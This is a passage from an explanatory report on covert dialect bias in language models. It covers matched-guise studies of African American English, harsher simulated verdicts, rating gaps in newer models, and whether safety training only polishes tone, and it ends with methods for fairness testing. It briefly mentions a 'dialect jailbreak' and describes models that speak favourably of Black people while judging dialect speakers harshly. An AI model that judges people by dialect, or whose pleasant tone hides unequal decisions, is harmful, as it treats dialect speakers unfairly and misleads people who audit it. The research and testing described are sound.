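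A less negative answer can also be less informative. One of the openings was about a former US congressman convicted of corruption. When users said they were Black or Singaporean, the models mostly gave vague answers about matters such as "legal trouble". When users wrote in African American English or Singlish, the models said the congressman had been convicted and gone to prison.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Gemma gave 630 evasions to users who said they were Black, 116 to users who wrote in African American English, and 95 to users who wrote in standard English without stating an identity. Most of the drop from 630 to 116 therefore seems to come from leaving out the personal introduction. The paper instead attributes the lower failure rate for dialect requests to a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training.

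### Harsher judgements of African American English

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that models can describe a group positively and still judge its members harshly. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They adapted a linguistics method called the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

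The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.

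For each adjective, they then calculated

association = average over all pairs of ln(probability after the African American English version / probability after the standard version)

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after a tweet in African American English and 0.001 after its translation, that pair would contribute ln(2), or 0.69, to the average. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more strongly with African American English.

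The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English. They were also among the five that people had most often chosen for African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

The models were much more favourable when the prompts named Black people directly. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations with Black people were all positive, including "brilliant", but those with speakers of African American English were all negative.

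Hofmann and colleagues also had the models decide imaginary trials in which the defendant's only statement was one of the tweets. The models had to choose between conviction and acquittal for an unspecified crime, or between life imprisonment and death for a murder.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

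Every model tested on convictions convicted speakers of African American English more often, and all but T5 also sentenced them to death more often. A sentiment scorer would not detect this bias, because the word "convicted" gets the same score whoever the defendant is.

Asking the models to explain their decisions might not have revealed the bias either. Hofmann and colleagues did not ask for explanations, partly because models' explanations often don't match how they reach their answers. For example, a chatbot that turns Maria down for promotion may write that she "would benefit from more experience", which sounds reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that it promoted Mark with the same experience.

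The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Singer, musician and comedian also ranked high, which fits a flattering stereotype about Black people and entertainment.

The trials were very artificial. No court would sentence someone based on a tweet about bad dreams, and dialect would probably matter less if the model also had real evidence. The tweets contain casual spellings such as "cus", so the models might have been reacting to informality. The researchers tested this with Appalachian English and with text that had random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

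### Dialect in newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three generally gave the standard versions higher ratings for good traits and lower ratings for bad ones.

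The gap was largest for traits related to wording. Ratings of how articulate a tweet was differed by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a medium-sized gap. Some of this may reflect formality, since the models were rating the tweets and not their writers. Lower ratings for intelligence are harder to defend when both versions mean the same thing.

The gaps usually grew when the models rated both versions side by side, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. Similarly, the earlier finding was that models show more gender bias when they compare two candidates directly. This is relevant to any employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants.

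Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study at Dalhousie University in Canada. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They tested how strongly ten models associated each writer with words such as "trustworthy" and "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

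A model's harsh judgments of African American English could stem from the race of the dialect's speakers or from its low prestige. Adding the Nigerian varieties helps separate these explanations, because Nigerian Standard English and Pidgin differ much more in prestige than in the likely race of their speakers.

A test of a model's answers can detect dialect bias if it asks for a judgement. Kondapally and colleagues found this bias in ordinary numerical ratings. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says that ordinary tests of answers won't detect the bias because it lies in the probabilities of words and not in the final text, but that is too pessimistic given these ratings.

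*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines Straattaal, an informal variety of Dutch that developed among young people in multicultural cities. It borrows words from several languages. For example, "doekoe" (money) comes from Sranan, a language of Suriname. Models consistently associated Straattaal words with people from a migration background, as did the study's 83 participants. The association was stronger in larger and newer models.

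This association isn't necessarily a prejudice, because Straattaal developed partly among migrants and their children. It could still do harm if a recruitment chatbot guessed an applicant's background from a few words and treated the applicant differently. A sentiment score for "doekoe" would not show the association.

Oldenhof and colleagues also describe research in which models associated speakers of German dialects with traits such as carelessness and treated them differently in simulated hiring. According to AIhub, the bias was stronger in larger models of the same family and remained when the researchers compared dialect with misspelled standard German.

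### Does safety training only improve the tone?

Developers train chatbots to be polite and to avoid offensive statements, which could improve their results on sentiment tests without making their decisions fairer. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri compares developers' progress to "whack-a-mole", because they improve only what people have criticised.

Hofmann and colleagues found direct support for this by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from -2 to +2.

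| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names Black people | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Contains African American English | -1.15 | -1.03 |

The feedback made the model much more positive about Black people when a prompt named them, but had no statistically significant effect on its associations with the dialect. The first change was statistically significant. However, GPT-3.5 may also have differed from GPT-3 in other ways, and the comparison covers associations with adjectives, not decisions.

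A pleasant tone can also hide differences because VADER's formula squeezes high totals together. Two appraisals with totals of 1 and 1.5 get scores of 0.25 and 0.36. If a more effusive chatbot raises the totals to 10 and 15, the scores become 0.93 and 0.97. The second appraisal contains 50% more praise in both cases, but the gap in scores shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04.

The newer studies only partly support the objection. If safety training hid prejudice whenever a prompt named a group, naming the dialect should make models fairer. Kondapally and colleagues found that it made Llama and DeepSeek-V3 fairer when they rated tweets separately, but made DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini more biased when they compared tweets side by side. Naming the dialect also strengthened the bias in the German research, and models associated Straattaal with migrants even when the researchers asked them to rate the words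 openly.

Decisions have also changed in some cases. Guey and colleagues found that recent models usually favoured women over equally qualified men, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no significant gaps between groups in its planned comparisons. Developers may have reduced the old biases in obvious cases, such as a name on a job application, but not where dialect is the only clue to someone's identity.

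Safety training can introduce bias. It often uses a reward model, a program that scores possible answers so that the language model learns which ones people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues found that reward models are biased against African American English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that performance gaps between dialects build up throughout a model's development, so fixing the reward model alone wouldn't be enough.

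The bias is also hard to train away. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings as its standard English version. The gaps narrowed for some traits but widened for others.

A better test of the objection would measure the sentiment of one model's appraisals and its promotion decisions, both before and after safety training. If the sentiment gap closed while the promotion gap stayed the same, the training would have improved only the tone of the appraisals.

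Even then, tone would be worth measuring, because it is part of how people are treated. A Black driver in Oakland who got the same fine as a white driver but less respect had a worse experience. Employees also have reason to complain if a chatbot is curt with them and friendly to their colleagues, even if everyone gets the same pay rise. A company should therefore keep its sentiment test, but it needs other tests before it can call the chatbot fair.

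### Testing decisions, accuracy and content

The company could test its chatbot's decisions by giving it 500 work records, each once under a woman's name and once under a man's, and asking whether to promote the employee. Suppose it recommends promotion for 300 of the men and 275 of the women. It makes the same decision for both names in 455 pairs, recommends only the man in 35, and recommends only the woman in 10. If gender made no difference, the 45 pairs with different decisions should split about evenly. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

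A lender could do the same with loan applications. It should ask for an interest rate as well as a yes or no, because a bias of half a percentage point in the rate might not change any approvals.

The same test works for dialect if each applicant's statement has two versions with the same meaning. Native speakers should write or check both versions. *Dialect vs Demographics* used requests that the researchers drafted with help from a language model, and real users may write quite differently.

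Accuracy tests compare how often a chatbot gives each group correct answers. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues found that models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by up to 20% when the questions were in a dialect other than standard English. Three features caused most of the drop in several dialects: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there".

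The company could write 100 questions about its holiday and sick-pay rules, put them to the chatbot in each dialect, and compare the shares of correct answers. This also avoids the errors that sentiment scorers make on dialect text, because the company checks the answers against its own rules. The company should count evasions separately, as with refusals.

Human readers can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as condescension or a misunderstood expression. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English evaluate answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Readers from the group concerned are especially useful, because others may not recognise that a friendly answer does not address what the writer meant.

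People reading texts one at a time can easily miss omissions, though. Before the study of animal stories, Walsh and a colleague had read hundreds of children's books. Walsh told Seattle's Child that the books hadn't felt as male-dominated as the figures later showed they were. To find out whether its chatbot leaves women out, the company should have it invent several hundred outstanding employees and count how many are women.
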